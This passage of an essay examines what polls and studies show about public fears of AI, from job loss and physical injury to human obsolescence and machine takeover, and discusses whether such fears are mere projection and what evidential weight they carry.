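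People who feel threatened by AI do not necessarily want to stop it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes four experiments in which people judged more autonomous AI to be more harmful but were no more likely to support bans on advanced AI. Perceived harm and support for the bans were still correlated (0.45 to 0.58), so each accounts for about 20 to 34 percent of the variation in the other. The paper notes that its measures did not separate realistic threats from symbolic ones, such as threats to human uniqueness and values.

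People mention both kinds of threat when they choose their own words. Ferrari et al. describe a Japanese study in which 900 people commented freely on videos of humanlike robots in everyday situations. Many feared that someone would use the robots for evil, and many feared that the robots would damage human relationships and identity.

### What the polls measure

Polls have larger samples, but each question measures only the fear it describes. A 2016 British Science Association poll of the British public received more than 2,000 responses, according to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity*. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports that 60 percent thought robots or AI would lead to fewer jobs within ten years. Only 36 percent believed that AI development threatened humanity's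 long-term survival.

These figures do not show that people fear unemployment more than extinction. Respondents to the jobs question gave a forecast, and someone who hates his job might look forward to losing it. People may also dread extinction far more but think it much less likely. The survival question did not distinguish between machines killing everyone and humanity dwindling in comfort, the distinction Asimov cared about.

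American polls show how much the wording matters. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked how AI would affect the number of jobs over the next twenty years, and 64 percent of adults expected fewer. A Reuters/Ipsos poll a year later asked about concern instead of expectation, and 71 percent were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, while 77 percent were concerned about its use to stir up political chaos. Political chaos is a harm that people would do to one another with machines, rather than an injury by a runaway robot or a form of replacement. In a 2025 YouGov poll, about four in ten Americans were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race.

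Britons also worry about work. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes a King's College London survey in which one in five people thought AI would lead to civil unrest. Two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. More than half supported guaranteeing retraining for workers displaced by AI and paying for it with a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. These policies would help people who fear losing an income, but would do little for those who fear that human beings will no longer matter.

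Broader questions are even less useful for identifying which fear people have. After chatbots became popular, the UK government's regular survey *Public attitudes to data and AI* found that a growing share of the public expected AI to harm society overall. People often described their feelings with words such as "scary" and "worry", which could refer to almost any fear.

Injury seems to matter more when people think about particular machines. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) describes a Royal Society survey in which Britons were more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. Physical danger cannot be the whole explanation, because a wrong diagnosis can also kill, but a car crash is easier to picture.

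None of these polls tests Asimov's ranking directly. A pollster could test it by asking which would be worse: machines that occasionally injure people but stay under human control, or machines that never injure anyone but take over all work and all important decisions. The existing polls show that people fear both injury and supplantation, but not whether they fear supplantation more.

### Protector or successor

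Polls also record what people fear but not why. Koçak and colleagues catalogued the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made on each side of several questions, including whether advanced AI will be humanity's protector or its successor. The most common optimistic argument, which five guests made, was that AI could deal with threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The most common pessimistic argument, which six guests made, was that machines would match human abilities, leave people with no necessary role and become the dominant beings on Earth. That outcome is close to what Asimov meant by supplantation, because it could happen without anyone being hurt.

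Some guests made much the same forecast but disagreed about whether that future would be good, a question no discovery about AI would settle. Four argued that machines could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died out, which the analysis classed as optimistic. Two argued that machines would outlast fragile humans over cosmic timescales, which it classed as pessimistic.

Koçak and colleagues looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. In arguments about existential risk, about 40 percent of these were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts and only 11 percent about values. Loss of control also came up more often than obsolescence. Twelve podcast guests argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for people, while six made the argument about obsolescence. These counts are only a rough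 guide to how much people fear each outcome, however, and podcast guests often talk about whatever the host asks.

Values played a larger part in the debate about artificial companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued on the podcast that conversational AI could reduce loneliness. In another episode, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said that AI's growing presence in relationships worried him because real human contact is preferable. He did not dispute the reductions in loneliness that Kuyda cited. Better safeguards could not answer his objection, because it applies even to a companion that works perfectly.

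### Whether the fear is only a projection

Some people dismiss the fear of machine successors as projection, which means attributing one's own impulses to someone else. On this view, people have conquered and displaced other people for thousands of years, so they imagine that machines will do the same to them. Others put the fear down to status anxiety or to films. One guest in Koçak and colleagues' catalogue said that prominent men in science were used to being the smartest people around and felt threatened by anything smarter. Two guests blamed a century of stories about robot takeovers.

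Some of these explanations may be correct, but explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing and picturing a snake with its tail in its mouth. That was a poor reason to believe benzene is a ring, but he was right. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy.

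People can use psychology to explain away confidence about AI as well as fear of it. Six of the podcast guests argued that complacency and denial were delaying work on AI safety, partly because researchers found the dangers too unsettling to think about. If a psychological explanation were enough to refute a belief, it would refute both the confidence and the fear.

An explanation of this kind can still show that the fear is poor evidence. Suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that machines will take control from people, and then learn that most people are afraid of it. If people would be just as afraid whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 20 percent. If the chance of such widespread fear were 90 percent when the danger was real and 60 percent when it was not, the estimate should rise to about 27 percent (0.18 / 0.66). A successful psychological explanation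 would return the estimate to 20 percent, not reduce it to zero.

The history of the fear suggests that it should raise estimates of the likelihood of replacement only slightly. Asimov thought the fear of supplantation had risen again after the First World War, when no machine was close to matching human intelligence. The public is also not especially well informed about AI. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe it, a quarter of the answers mentioned robots. Widespread fear gives governments a reason to ask people what they want to protect, but it is not a measure of how likely replacement is.

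A fear can come from fiction and still be reasonable. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) points out that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful technology, but that fiction also lets the public examine such scenarios, dismiss unfounded fears and consider far-fetched ones. *Erewhon* is a satire, but Butler's point about competition doesn't depend on anyone being afraid of machines.
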